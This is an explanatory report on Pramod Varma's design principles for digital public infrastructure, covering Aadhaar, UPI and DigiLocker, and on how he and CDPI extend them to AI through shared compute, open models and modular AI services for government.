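# Pramod Varma's design principles for digital public infrastructure and how he extends them to AI

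## Varma's design principles and how they work in Aadhaar and UPI

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, that public and private bodies can build services on. The best-known set is India Stack, which includes Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that covers about 1.4 billion people; eSign, which lets people sign documents from a phone; DigiLocker, a wallet for official certificates; and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. Brazil's payment system Pix and Estonia's data exchange X-Road are also DPI.

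Pramod Varma was the chief architect of Aadhaar. A computer scientist from a small town in Kerala, he left a career in technology start-ups in 2009 to volunteer on the identity project, and later helped design eSign, DigiLocker and UPI. His 2025 slide deck, *The Future of DPI*, lists his current posts as co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity, which develops infrastructure for exchanging assets across borders and industries, and co-chair of the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI). He also co-created Beckn, an open protocol for ordering goods and services across apps. CDPI began work in March 2023. According to its *The DPI Wiki* (2024), the centre advises governments free of charge, is funded by philanthropy and offers no software of its own.

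Varma's 2023 World Bank slides, the Centre for DPI's *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Thinking*, define DPI as a set of technology building blocks that use open standards and operate under enabling rules and open, participatory governance. The blocks are meant to drive innovation, inclusion and competition. The model is the internet, whose designers published protocols for moving information and left other people to build websites, shops and video calls. Varma contrasts this with ordinary government digitisation, in which a ministry writes a tender, picks a vendor and buys one complete system for a sector such as agriculture. That method assumes the ministry already knows the right solution and can pay for all of it.

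### The cost of a five-dollar customer

Varma explains his principles by starting with people who have very little money. In *Digital Identity 02*, a 2023 episode of a Microsoft podcast, he recalled that fewer than 17 per cent of Indians had a bank account in 2009. Before opening an account, a bank had to carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which meant verifying the applicant's identity and handling the paperwork. A bank that spends more on those checks than it can earn from a five-dollar deposit will turn the depositor away. Stricter rules against terrorist financing after 2001 shut out still more people. Applicants could also lose a day's wages by travelling to a distant office.

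India Stack uses separate systems to reduce these costs. Aadhaar lets people prove who they are without going to an office, eSign and DigiLocker replace paper, and UPI replaces cash.

In *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*, an interview on the podcast Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing, Varma says that an identity check used to cost 25 dollars and now costs 10 cents. His rupee figures in Sattva Knowledge Institute's *Decoding Digital Public goods and Digital Public Infrastructure with Dr Pramod Varma* (2023) suggest that the 25 dollars refers to investment accounts. There he says the cost of opening a mutual fund account fell from about 1,500 rupees (roughly 20 dollars) to 15 rupees, and the cost of opening a bank account from 150 rupees or a little more (about 2 dollars) to 1.5 rupees. These are Varma's own loose estimates, but whichever starting figure is right, a hundredfold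 fall would make many small depositors viable customers rather than loss-making ones.

The share of Indians with bank accounts rose from under 20 per cent to 80 per cent in nine years, according to Varma's World Bank slides. In the Sattva Knowledge Institute interview, he credits Aadhaar, Jan Dhan (the government's campaign to open accounts for people without one), the readiness of banks and regulators, and better connectivity. He thinks it is very hard to separate their effects. He would judge infrastructure by how many organisations use it and for how many different purposes. This is a reasonable measure of infrastructure, but it does not show how much people benefit from using it.

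### Five principles and a test of reuse

The World Bank slides set out five principles of technical architecture:

1. Interoperability through open specifications. Anyone can read the rules by which systems exchange messages, so products from different makers work together.
2. Minimalist, reusable building blocks. The public body builds one small part that does one job, and leaves complete solutions to others.
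3. Diverse, inclusive innovation by public and private bodies. Outside organisations build services through open APIs, which are published interfaces that any qualifying program can use, and people can reach those services in several ways, with or without a phone.
4. Federated and decentralised design. Data stays, where possible, with the organisation that collected it.
5. Security and privacy by design. Each system should know as little as it can while still doing its job.

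Varma's favourite illustration of minimalism is GPS, which supplies three numbers for latitude, longitude and altitude. Its builders did not have to foresee taxi apps or food delivery, and a GPS designed around one idea of how people should travel would probably have suited those businesses less well.

Unbundling, which Varma explains in interviews, means splitting a service into separate steps that different organisations can provide and recombine. CDPI treats it as how designers find minimal blocks. They take four or five large, quite different uses and look for the step they all share. Before Aadhaar, every Indian welfare scheme and every bank had to establish who an applicant was, so identity was an obvious block to build once and share. Varma would then test the idea on organisations that might adopt it, and start building only when some of them had committed to using it.

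The host of the Sattva podcast applied Varma's method to farming and proposed a shared system of land-quality and climate data, supported by satellite images. Varma thought this far too complicated. He first wanted to know whether a lender could tell that the farmer was a real person, and whether the farmer had a bank account. He thinks infrastructure supplies the conditions that everything else needs to work, but doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Designers who insist that it must solve the whole problem end up building a full solution.

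Varma also applies a test of reuse, which he stated in 2023 and repeated in 2025: "If it can't be reused by others, it's not DPI!" He gives the example of a government job portal, which fails because the next ministry that wants one has to build the whole thing again. Aadhaar meets this test, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, likewise points out that new services can rely on Aadhaar instead of building their own identity systems.

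The Centre for DPI (CDPI) is less consistent about how strictly to apply the principles. Its guide *About the DPI Wiki* (2024) says that a digital identity system that is not minimalist or reusable "cannot be considered" DPI, but it also advises against a yes-or-no checklist and describes systems that mature into DPI by degrees. The gradual view fits the Indian systems better, because they follow some of the principles more closely than others.

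### What Aadhaar and DigiLocker do with data

Besides biometrics, Aadhaar records four facts about a person: name, gender, address, and date of birth or age. Accepting an age matters because, by Varma's account, half the country did not know their date of birth when enrolment began. Every compulsory field on a form excludes the people who cannot fill it in. If the form demanded a father's name, officials would have to turn some orphans away or invent exceptions for them. In Maiya and Varma's *Transforming banking with digital infrastructure* (2024), an interview by an executive of the banking-software firm Infosys Finacle, Varma says a longer form could have excluded orphans and people with disabilities.

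A short form also limits what a thief or an overreaching official can learn from the record, so keeping it short serves both minimalism and privacy by design. This protection is limited because the record includes fingerprints, which are more sensitive than most of the fields the designers left out.

Programs outside the identity authority use Aadhaar mainly to confirm that a person is who they claim to be or, with the person's consent, to obtain the basic details needed to open an account. The identity authority has no part in deciding whether to grant a loan or pay a pension.

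Enrolment relied on outside organisations. The authority had about 150 staff, 20 of them in technology, and paid local partners around 40 rupees for each Aadhaar number they generated. The partners knew the language and customs of their area and did the travelling. They used software they could not alter, so the authority kept control of the security steps. A billion people received an identity this way in six and a half years.

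A digital identity that existed only on a smartphone would have excluded most of those people. Aadhaar is therefore also available on paper, with a digitally signed QR code. The authority signs the data in the code with a private key that nobody else holds. A clerk with a scanner and the matching public key can confirm, without contacting the authority, that the authority signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The clerk still has to check that the paper belongs to the person holding it.

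People who cannot manage an Aadhaar check by themselves can go to a terminal where an operator helps them, much as a shopkeeper handles a card payment. UPI has a similar arrangement. On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, Varma says that people without phones make 120 to 150 million UPI payments a month with their fingerprints. That is under 1 per cent of the 18 billion monthly UPI payments he cites in the same conversation, though he puts the number of Indians without a phone at 300 million.

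DigiLocker is an example of the federated principle. A university keeps its own register of degrees, a transport office keeps its own register of driving licences, and the user's DigiLocker account holds links to those documents. When the user opens a certificate or shares it with an employer, the app fetches it from the issuer, and a digital signature lets the employer check it without calling the university. If the issuer corrects a mistake, the next person to open the document sees the correction. The drawback is that DigiLocker depends on many separate offices, whose computers must be working when someone requests a document.

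ANI's *Digital India 2.0* (2026) reported that India's IT ministry counted more than 9 billion documents and over 700 million users in June 2026.

CDPI defends this arrangement by arguing that a single large store of data becomes a "honeypot" that attracts repeated attacks. It also calls the belief that one well-guarded central system is safer "false", but cites no figures on breaches to support this. Aadhaar fits the federated principle poorly because its enrolment records are held in one central repository, as its critics often point out.

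### A 100-rupee payment through UPI

UPI is the clearest case of a shared part with competing services around it. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, launched it in 2016, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit, operates it. Suppose Asha, who banks with Bank A, wants to send 100 rupees to Ravi, who banks with Bank B. She uses an app from Company C, which is not a bank.

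1. Asha registers once. Company C cannot join UPI by itself, so it works through a member bank, known as a payment service provider (PSP) bank. The PSP bank authenticates Asha and links her account at Bank A to a UPI ID, which serves as her payment address. Under the division of roles that NPCI publishes, she must be free to link an account at any bank on the platform.
2. She scans Ravi's QR code or enters his phone number, and types in the amount. She does not need his account number.
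3. She approves the payment with a secret PIN. The app sends the encrypted instruction to NPCI by way of the PSP bank.
4. NPCI works out where Ravi's account is and asks Bank A to take 100 rupees from Asha. Bank A checks the PIN and her balance, and debits her account.
5. NPCI tells Bank B to add 100 rupees to Ravi's account. Both customers receive a confirmation within seconds.
6. Bank A now owes Bank B 100 rupees. NPCI combines this debt with all the other payments between member banks, and the banks settle the net amounts at fixed times.

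The shared part is NPCI's platform, its rules and the common format for messages, addresses and QR codes. The platform doesn't hold customers' savings. Banks compete for deposits and app companies compete for users. Ravi can receive the money through a different app from the one Asha uses, or through his bank's own app.

In *The organisation of digital payments in India*, Cornelli, Frost and colleagues (2024) contrast India with China and Kenya, where dominant private systems drove the spread of digital payments. They attribute much of UPI's growth to how easily outside developers can build apps for it, but also find that Google Pay and PhonePe have gained very large market shares. UPI is partly federated, because the banks keep the money and the account records, and partly centralised, because every instruction between banks passes through NPCI.

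Privacy in this example depends partly on technology and partly on regulation. The phone number or QR code hides Ravi's account details from Asha. Cornelli and colleagues write that app companies in Company C's position cannot collect data on individual transactions. But NPCI's published roles require app companies to store in India any transaction data they collect while handling payments, which implies that they do collect some. The two accounts are consistent only if the restriction is mainly on what the companies may do with the data afterwards.

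Asha pays no fee. In September 2026 the government announced a 0.4 per cent charge, capped at 300 rupees, on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, according to Rediff's *Government Introduces Charges On Large UPI Merchant Payments, Ends Zero-MDR Regime* (2026). Payments between individuals stay free, and a 100-rupee payment to a shop would also fall below the threshold.

The number of such payments is very large, but one widely available figure for it is wrong. Digital Trust Hui's *Trust Infrastructure for Real-World Ecosystems* (2026), a New Zealand conference's report of a talk that Varma gave in August 2026, puts UPI at 33 billion transactions a month. The official counts are well below that:

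- The IT ministry's annual figure of 241.6 billion, from June 2026, works out at about 20 billion a month.
- The Reserve Bank counted 133 billion payments in the first half of 2026, or about 22 billion a month, as reported in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).
- NPCI's figure for September was 24.07 billion. October brought 25.47 billion, a monthly high according to EconoTimes' *India’s UPI Processes 25.47 Billion Transactions Worth ₹31.53 Trillion in October* (2026).
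- In November the count slipped to 24.72 billion, as IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reported.

If October set the record, no earlier month can have reached 33 billion. In August, 23 or 24 billion would have fitted the official series, so the talk or the write-up may contain a slip.

The Reserve Bank's report contains better evidence for Varma's argument about cost. UPI carried 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6 per cent by value. The average payment was 1,297 rupees, down from 1,848 in 2021. People use UPI for small everyday sums, and a fee of even a few rupees would be a significant addition to them. Older Indian transfer services charge customers between 1 and 25 rupees, and 25 rupees would be a quarter of Asha's payment.

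### Unbundling a loan

Varma regards lending as one of the next services to split into separate parts. In his 2024 interview, credited to Maiya and Varma, he divides a loan into four stages: checking identity, scoring credit, disbursing the money and collecting repayments. Today one bank usually does all four. If open APIs connected the stages, a specialist could handle each one, and a lender could change its scoring firm without rebuilding the rest.

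Much of the infrastructure for such a loan already exists. Aadhaar can verify the borrower's identity. For the scoring, the borrower can share bank records through Account Aggregator, an Indian system for passing financial data between institutions with the customer's consent. The lender can pay out the money over UPI and collect the instalments through UPI Autopay, which handles recurring payments. Only the scoring requires much judgement, and lenders would have the most reason to compete on it.

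The case for doing this rests on the cost of small transactions. Varma gives the example of a small business that wants to borrow 50,000 rupees for two or three weeks at 12 per cent a year. Over three weeks, the interest comes to about 345 rupees. He estimates that processing a farm loan by hand, with surveyors inspecting the land, costs about 5,000 rupees and takes about 20 days. A bank with costs near that level would lose money on the small business even if it repaid on time. With digital checks, Varma expects the farm loan to take two hours and cost about 50 rupees to process. At that cost, the three-week loan would leave the bank nearly 300 rupees to cover its own borrowing, defaults and profit. The figures are rough and come from two different kinds of loan, but 5,000 rupees is so far above 345 that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were well off.

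Even when several firms share the work of making a loan, the bank or other regulated lender that made it bears the loss if the borrower fails to repay. Cheap processing also makes it easier to lend to people who should not borrow. Varma acknowledges that a proposal for very fast lending will make a central banker think of over-indebtedness and a subprime crisis, and he accepts that such services have to advance in small yearly steps.

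## Varma's case for applying the same principles to AI

Very small loans are also an area where Varma thinks DPI needs AI. In *He quit his own company to build Aadhaar, UPI, ONDC for India*, a mid-2024 interview on the Prime Venture Partners Podcast, he described a shopkeeper who wants to borrow 10,000 rupees for two weeks. Banks still find that loan too expensive to make, and Varma said that "DPI alone won't solve it."

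Varma argues that AI works best in countries that already have DPI, and that countries should build AI the way India built DPI, from open and shared parts. These claims need different evidence, and a government could accept either one and reject the other. It could run a closed American model on top of its identity system, or pay for open models without having a digital identity system.

### AI on top of DPI

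Varma argued for putting AI on top of DPI in a short keynote at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026) is machine-made and gets several names wrong, but the argument is clear. Much of the discussion about AI in India was about whether the country could build its own large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Varma said an LLM was "only one part of it". In his view, India's advantage came from the previous decade's digital investments, which had produced programmable services and a large supply of verifiable data.

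The services are programmable because every component has an API. A program that helps a shopkeeper apply for a loan can send a request to each system in turn. Varma pointed to companies that had already built on these APIs, almost certainly the payment app PhonePe and the brokers Zerodha and Groww (transcribed as "fun pay" and "the road and grow"). Their growth suggests that open APIs help software businesses, and it is reasonable to expect the same for AI services. But Varma did not compare an AI service that uses DPI with one that does not.

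The data comes from everyday transactions. Businesses that pay India's goods and services tax (GST) have issued billions of machine-readable, cryptographically protected invoices. Electronic toll tags create similar records of goods moving by road. A lender's AI model could estimate a shop's income from its invoices, and the lender could check that nobody had altered them, which is much harder with a photocopied ledger.

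Digital signatures protect an AI system against tampered invoices, but not against invoices that were false from the start. Two companies can sign invoices to each other for goods they never deliver. In AIM's 2024 interview *India's UPI Moment in AI Will Be Driven by Usage, Not Production*, Varma said that the GST system uses AI to detect "circular loops" and other signs of fraud.

Varma's argument also depends on people giving permission for their data to be used. He said the data trail was "even more beautiful" when individuals own and control it, and he credited India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act with giving them the right to do so. If the shopkeeper chooses to share her invoices, the lender has a legitimate reason to run them through a model. Her consent means less if she needs the money badly or cannot read the terms. Each invoice also names a buyer, so her consent can expose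 the buyer's business.

Varma thinks DPI needs AI to reach more people. On the Prime Venture Partners Podcast he estimated that UPI had reached 400 to 500 million people, far fewer than Aadhaar. He put eSign and DigiLocker at 100 to 200 million, and digital health services at fewer than 100 million. The more complicated the task, the fewer people used the system. He blamed forms, which even well-educated people struggle to fill in, and proposed letting people speak their requests instead. A user would ask to pay her electricity bill, the AI system would find the bill, and she would enter her PIN. He also wants AI to cut the cost of processing insurance claims, so that insurers can afford to sell very cheap policies.

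India's identity authority is trying some of this. It has partnered with the start-up Sarvam AI to add voice interaction and real-time fraud alerts to Aadhaar services in 10 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The AI system will run on the authority's premises. In its *DPI-AI Framework* (2026), CDPI recommends a similar arrangement to other governments, with AI as a separate layer that connects to identity, payments and data exchange.

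### The prediction that countries will do "10x or 50x better"

In the keynote, Varma predicted that in ten years, countries that have put AI on top of DPI "would have done 10x or 50x better" in "economic progress and growth" than countries with no such infrastructure. He called the prediction bold and did not name a measure, a model or a source for it.

If he meant the size of the economy, the prediction is implausible. If two economies started out equal, one would have to outgrow the other by about 26 per cent a year to be ten times larger after a decade, and by about 48 per cent a year to be fifty times larger. China's economy grew by an average of roughly 10 per cent a year in its fastest decades.

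He may have meant growth rates. An economy that grows by 5 per cent a year does ten times better, in that sense, than one that grows by 0.5 per cent. Such gaps are common, and they depend as much on the slower country's poor performance as on anything the faster one has built.

Only the speech's start-up figures rise at close to the predicted pace. Varma said India had gone from 1,000 start-ups in 2016 to 100,000, and he thought a forecast of 1 million by 2035 was very likely to be met. These figures include companies regardless of what they earn, and he gave no comparable figures for countries without DPI. He accepted that many of the start-ups would fail.

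Varma was more cautious on *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, where he called digital infrastructure necessary but not sufficient. A new highway produces little economic activity if few people own cars or can drive. On that view, DPI and AI together would not guarantee any particular amount of growth.

### Where the 47-year estimate comes from

Varma's best-known evidence that DPI speeds up development is about bank accounts. In his 2023 slides for the Centre for DPI, he wrote that India's rise to 80 per cent account ownership would otherwise have taken 47 years. He cited the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The figure comes from D'Silva, Filková and colleagues (2019), in *The design of digital financial infrastructure*, who worked it out as follows:

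1. They took 2011 data for 121 countries and territories and fitted a line relating income per person to the share of adults with a bank account. As income rose from $5,000 to $20,000, the share rose from 30 per cent to almost 80 per cent.
2. They estimated that 27 per cent of Indian adults had an account in 2008. They had no data for that year, so they started from the 2011 figure and worked backwards using the growth in commercial bank accounts. They then assumed that India lay on the fitted line.
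3. They projected India's income per person forward from 2008, using the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts from that April and World Bank population projections. India reached the income that goes with 80 per cent ownership in 2055, which is 47 years after 2008.

D'Silva and colleagues called this "one rough estimate" of what would have happened if India had relied only on traditional growth. It is a useful benchmark because it shows that India reached 80 per cent at a much lower income than the 2011 pattern would predict.

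The comparison is with income growth alone, so it cannot show how much of the time saved was due to DPI rather than Jan Dhan, mobile phones and everything else that helped people open accounts. A snapshot of rich and poor countries in one year is also a weak guide to how any single country will change. Finally, the date depends heavily on the growth forecast. A fourfold rise in income, for example, takes about 35 years at 4 per cent a year but 24 years at 6 per cent.

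Other people dropped some of these qualifications when they repeated the figure. The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023) quotes the World Bank saying that the change "could have taken up to 47 years without DPIs", although the same sentence also credits Jan Dhan accounts and mobile phones. Varma's slides put the 2008 starting point below 20 per cent, whereas the BIS estimate was 27. On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, he rounded the 47 years to five decades and applied the figure to other industries, although the BIS estimate covers only bank accounts. He concluded that India would otherwise have needed until 2100.

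The estimate also does little to support a prediction about AI and economic growth. Opening an account is a single step that a government campaign can quickly get people to take, and it does not by itself raise anyone's income.

### Building AI itself from shared parts

In his 2025 slides for ID4Africa, a body that holds conferences on digital identity, Varma said that AI itself should follow DPI thinking. He wrote that DPI thinking could bring in an age of AI "in an equitable way", and listed four parts: democratised compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models), open data repositories, open-source models, and smaller LLMs that start from a use case.

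The list also appears in an online summary of Varma's *The Future of DPI (Keynote Address)* (2025), where the parts are meant to bring the next billion users into the digital economy. Varma did not say which of his five principles each part follows, so the pairings in this table are inferred from what the parts do.

| Part | Closest principle | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Democratised compute | Interoperability; innovation by many public and private bodies | Common specifications would let developers rent processing power from many suppliers. Chips are expensive, though, and each extra user adds to the cost. |
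| Open data repositories | Reusable building blocks | Many developers can train models on the same data. But the federated principle favours leaving data with whoever collected it, and personal data raises privacy problems. |
| Open-source models | Reusable building blocks | Anyone can download and adapt a model, so it passes Varma's test of reuse. Somebody still has to pay to train the next version. |
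| Smaller LLMs that start from a use case | Minimalism | They need less data and processing power, but each serves a narrow purpose. |

The small models fit the principles least well. GPS is small so that it can serve many uses, whereas a model that only drafts contracts under Indian law is small because it serves one use, which makes it more like an app than infrastructure. A large general model is far easier to reuse, but it isn't minimal. Keeping Aadhaar small also made it easier to reuse, but a developer working with language models often has to choose between small size and ease of reuse.

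Varma has directly connected AI with two of his principles. On the Prime Venture Partners Podcast he said that decentralisation would reach AI as it had other industries, although for now he saw a mixture of centralised and decentralised systems. His reasons were privacy and resilience, since an attack on one central system can stop everything that depends on it. He came close to his principle of diverse innovation on *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, where he called for hundreds of competing companies and innovators in technology instead of "one company, one choice for the world".

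An Indian government white paper also describes AI infrastructure as a set of shared building blocks, as GovInsider reports in *India looks towards a DPI approach to open up AI infrastructure*.

### His 2024 view that use matters more than production

In 2024 Varma expected India to gain more from using AI than from producing it. He told AIM that generative AI would have its "UPI moment" in India mainly through use. He was unsure whether India would produce another OpenAI, though he wished the country's model builders well and thought it unfair to write them off so early.

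He also expected large and specialised models to coexist. On the Prime Venture Partners Podcast, where he said he did not claim to be an AI expert, he called the large general model a "mothership". He thought companies would keep renting access to it through an API, while narrow models would handle jobs such as insurance paperwork more cheaply. He expected people to use these services mainly by voice, and told AIM that voice payments would send UPI "through the roof".

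His later statements mostly confirm this view. In Synapse's *How India is betting big on AI to reinvent its economy* (2025), he argued that voice would bring 500 million Indians into the transaction economy. The ID4Africa slides from the same year include smaller LLMs. In the 2026 keynote, he again played down the national LLM and urged entrepreneurs to spread AI, but did not mention voice.

Varma's emphasis may have changed since then. The programme of the Agentic AI Confluence (2026) lists a keynote by him on 24 September about how India could build and export AI orchestration, meaning software that coordinates models, data and tools to complete a task. That would make India a producer of one layer of AI as well as a user, but the description comes from the organisers, not from Varma.

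A survey by Google and the research firm Kantar found in April 2025 that 31 per cent of Indians had used generative AI. Sify reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India by February 2026, which fits Varma's forecast about usage, but those users depend on a foreign company. According to Sarvam AI's *India's sovereign large language model*, Sarvam is building large and small versions of a national model with government support. This fits Varma's forecast that both sizes would coexist, though the state is putting more into building models than his emphasis in 2024 would suggest.

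### What he says about the risks of AI

The host of *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing* asked Varma what safeguards India needs as AI develops and the gap between rich and poor widens. Varma answered that human curiosity makes progress impossible to stop, so he focuses on who benefits from it. He worries that a few people will control wealth, knowledge and decisions while everyone else becomes second-class.

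Varma also said that countries, and communities within them, should have reasonable control over their own future and not merely consume what others make. He wanted real competition and a wide choice of products too. He compared this with India's diversity, which he believes makes the country hard to destabilise.

When the host asked whether this conflicted with the interests of people who already hold wealth and power, Varma was not worried. He thought companies such as OpenAI would eventually have to care about their users, because a company that takes everything destroys its own customer base. His work on UPI suggests that the ability to leave is a stronger safeguard, because customers without it cannot put pressure on a company. Users of a UPI app can leave easily, but Varma did not explain what would make it equally easy to leave an AI company.

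On the Prime Venture Partners Podcast, the host mentioned a company that expected AI to cut its workforce by 50 to 60 per cent. Varma foresaw harsh effects in a few white-collar sectors but higher productivity for most Indians, who do farm, manual or service work. He expected some of the office job losses to lead to more very small businesses, whose owners would need funding and technical support. He did not estimate how many people would lose work or how many could make a living from such businesses.

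In these talks and interviews, Varma does not discuss false or biased answers from AI models, the use of AI for fraud or cyberattacks, or the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. After Varma's keynote at the summit, the moderator raised the question of new risks when introducing the panel. One panellist, Hans Wijayasuriya, told governments to put inclusion, integrity, safeguards and sovereignty first, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

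Some of Varma's proposals affect these risks anyway. In his electricity bill example, the user has to enter a PIN before any money moves. This stops the AI system from paying without her approval, but it doesn't help if the system reads out the wrong amount and she cannot check it on the screen. Both fraudsters and honest developers can use open-source models, and their makers cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

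## How the principles are applied to computing power, public services and AI agents

Organisations Varma has helped lead have turned his principles into designs for renting computing power, running public services with AI, and letting AI agents buy and sell. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as placing an order. Varma co-created the protocol for buying and selling, but his role in the other two designs is less clear.

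### Renting computing power from many small data centres

Democratised compute is the first item on Varma's list of parts for AI, and Open Cloud Compute (OCC) was an attempt to provide it. People+ai, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, began the project in late 2023. Varma was EkStep's chief technology officer, and the foundation is backed by Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who chaired the Aadhaar project. BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj* covered the public launch in May 2024. Varma repeated Nilekani's saying, "micro is the new mega", and the article quotes his prediction that perhaps hundreds of small providers would form one large network "powered by trust".

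Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall (2024), in *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]*, described OCC's design and the team's early research. Varma is neither an author nor a named adviser, so the evidence shows him supporting OCC but not designing it.

The team wanted to loosen the hold of a few large cloud companies on the market. Start-ups have trouble moving their data to another provider when their needs change, as Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, reported after meetings with founders, officials and researchers. OCC would put many small data centres on one open network, with common APIs similar to Beckn's. Suppose a start-up in Pune wants to run a customer-service chatbot for a month. A purchase would go roughly like this:

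1. The start-up opens any app connected to the network and enters the kind of chip it needs, the dates and its budget.
2. Data centres describe their offers in a common format, so the app can list one in Jaipur beside one in Chennai and compare their prices.
3. The app checks each provider's certificates. These are verifiable credentials, which carry digital signatures like the documents in DigiLocker.
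4. The start-up places its order with one provider, pays, and receives access to the machines.
5. If the service is poor, the start-up moves to another provider. The common APIs should spare it from rewriting much of its software.

This is only loosely comparable to UPI, although supporters called it a "UPI moment" for computing. A rupee is worth the same at any bank, but the value of an hour of computing depends on the chip, the connection, the software and the risk of a breakdown. Common formats make those differences easier to see but don't remove them. A UPI payment also takes seconds, while a customer may leave confidential data in a data centre for months. Rajagopalan and colleagues listed as an open question whether customers would trust the network with their data and code.

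Leaders at 35 organisations with headquarters in India or the United States filled in the project's short surveys. The team also interviewed seven people who choose computing services, six of them founders of software companies. That is a small group, but their reasons for staying with the large cloud companies were specific:

- Free credits. Young start-ups received $300,000 to $400,000 in credits from global cloud companies, which could last them for up to three years. A cheaper provider has little to offer a customer who isn't paying.
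- Missing software services. A customer of Google's cloud could enter its requirements and get a complete cluster of machines for training a model. With an Indian provider, it needed three or four engineers to manage the process by hand.
- Doubts about small providers. Some founders of growing companies were willing to try an Indian firm, but didn't know which ones were credible or could match the performance of the global companies.

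A directory with certificates would help with the doubts about small providers, but it would not address the credits or supply the missing software. Varma's minimalism leaves that software to other companies, which would want to see customers before building it, while the customers were waiting for the software.

The team looked for small first steps that avoided this problem. One was a list of spare capacity, like classified ads. Another was a set of guides to running open-source models on Indian clouds, for jobs such as writing product catalogues.

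Small data centres are better suited to running AI models than to training large ones. Many separate sites can share the work of answering users' questions, but training a large model usually takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them. Mohanty heard that most Indian start-ups were running finished models, not training new ones, although reliable data was lacking. OCC therefore fits Varma's 2024 view that India would gain more from using AI than from producing it. The government took a more direct route and set aside 4,568 crore rupees, more than $500 million, to build computing capacity, with a target of at least 10,000 AI chips.

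OCC's modest goal for 2024 was to go live and complete more than one transaction between an Indian provider and a customer. Its working group had nine volunteers, five of them active. Mohanty counted 24 partners in May 2024, including Oracle, Dell and Tata. BloombergQuint reported that 24 organisations attended a closed-door meeting with Nilekani, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to sell capacity.

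The idea was still under discussion in late 2025. In *Open Networks*, Schneider (2025) interviewed Sujith Nair, who founded Beckn with Varma and Nilekani. Nair described rides and energy trading as working uses of open networks, but said he and his colleagues were "talking with" companies about computing. He did not mention OCC by name, so his remark doesn't show whether the project met its goal.

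### Adding AI to public services one part at a time

The *DPI-AI Framework* starts from systems that governments already run. CDPI published it with the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore in February 2026, and CDPI's *Thought Leadership* page lists a publication with the same title under May. Varma co-chairs CDPI, but that alone doesn't mean the proposals are his.

The framework divides an AI service into parts:

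- An AI Block does one job, such as translating speech or classifying a document. Any authorised program can call it, and auditors can check what it did.
- A DPI Workflow combines AI Blocks with official rules, access to data and human oversight.
- A Public Agent is the AI interface that a citizen or an official uses. A public institution remains accountable for it.

The unbundling principle applies to AI. If translation is a separate block, the farm and health ministries can both use it, and either can later replace it.

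CDPI calls its method of modernising older systems "+1". A ministry keeps its existing system and adds one capability, such as voice input on a form. If the addition fails, the ministry can remove it and keep using the form.

The framework also covers how to turn safeguards into services that programs can call. Consent rules are usually written in documents that officials are expected to follow. If consent were a callable service, software would have to use it to check whether an applicant had agreed to share her land record, and stop if she had not.

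The framework points to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, as a way to connect AI systems with one another. According to Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations*, CDPI expects such standards to do for AI what APIs did for earlier digital systems. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) explains that before MCP gave agents a shared way to reach data sources, developers often had to build a custom connection to each one. This shared method could let agents work across government departments whose computer systems have never been connected.

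Hilton, in *DPI in the AI Era*, builds on the framework with the example of a farmer who applies for a climate subsidy. Hilton works for OpenFn, which makes software for running such workflows and so has an interest in the idea. With the framework's parts filled in, the application could run as follows:

1. The farmer describes her farm to a Public Agent in her own language. An AI Block turns her speech into a completed form, and the agent reads it back so that she can correct it.
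2. The DPI Workflow confirms her identity through the national identity system.
3. The workflow calls the consent safeguard. If she has agreed, it fetches her land and crop records from the offices that keep them.
4. Another AI Block compares the records with the form and flags any contradictions, such as two different sizes for the same field.
5. Ordinary software applies the subsidy rules. Hilton recommends keeping such rules separate from the AI, so that the same facts always give the same result.
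6. A caseworker examines the flagged records and decides whether to approve the subsidy. This is the human decision.
7. The payment system sends the money, and the workflow keeps a record of every step for auditors.

The caseworker's decision works as a check only if she can open the original records and has time to read them. An official with hundreds of cases a day may accept whatever the AI Block has flagged. The farmer's correction in the first step also matters, because a misheard field size could pass every later check if the land record is missing.

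A Public Agent can also work for officials. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a nurse who has to treat a child quickly. An AI agent guides her through checking the child's identity, medical records and eligibility for free care, but she still decides on the treatment.

Hilton's strongest example comes from Thailand, where UNICEF and the Ministry of Public Health already use OpenFn to connect a child-protection system to the government's AI model for estimating risk. When a vulnerable child arrives at a crisis centre, caseworkers can see the risk assessment and medical history on one screen. Hilton argues that the ministry could replace the model cheaply if a better one appeared. He gives no figures on how accurate the assessments are or whether children are safer.

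Replacing an AI model is also riskier than replacing most software. Two programs that check a digital signature correctly will give the same answer, but two risk models can fit the same connection and still rate the same child differently. Even a single model may behave differently after its maker updates it. According to Biometric Update, CDPI's framework warns that approving an AI Block once is not enough and suggests continuous certification. It describes deciding who should do the certifying as a challenge for governments.

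The framework's list of 11 challenges also includes how to define public and private AI Blocks. If only one company makes a block that works well in a local language, a ministry will depend on that company no matter how open the connection is.

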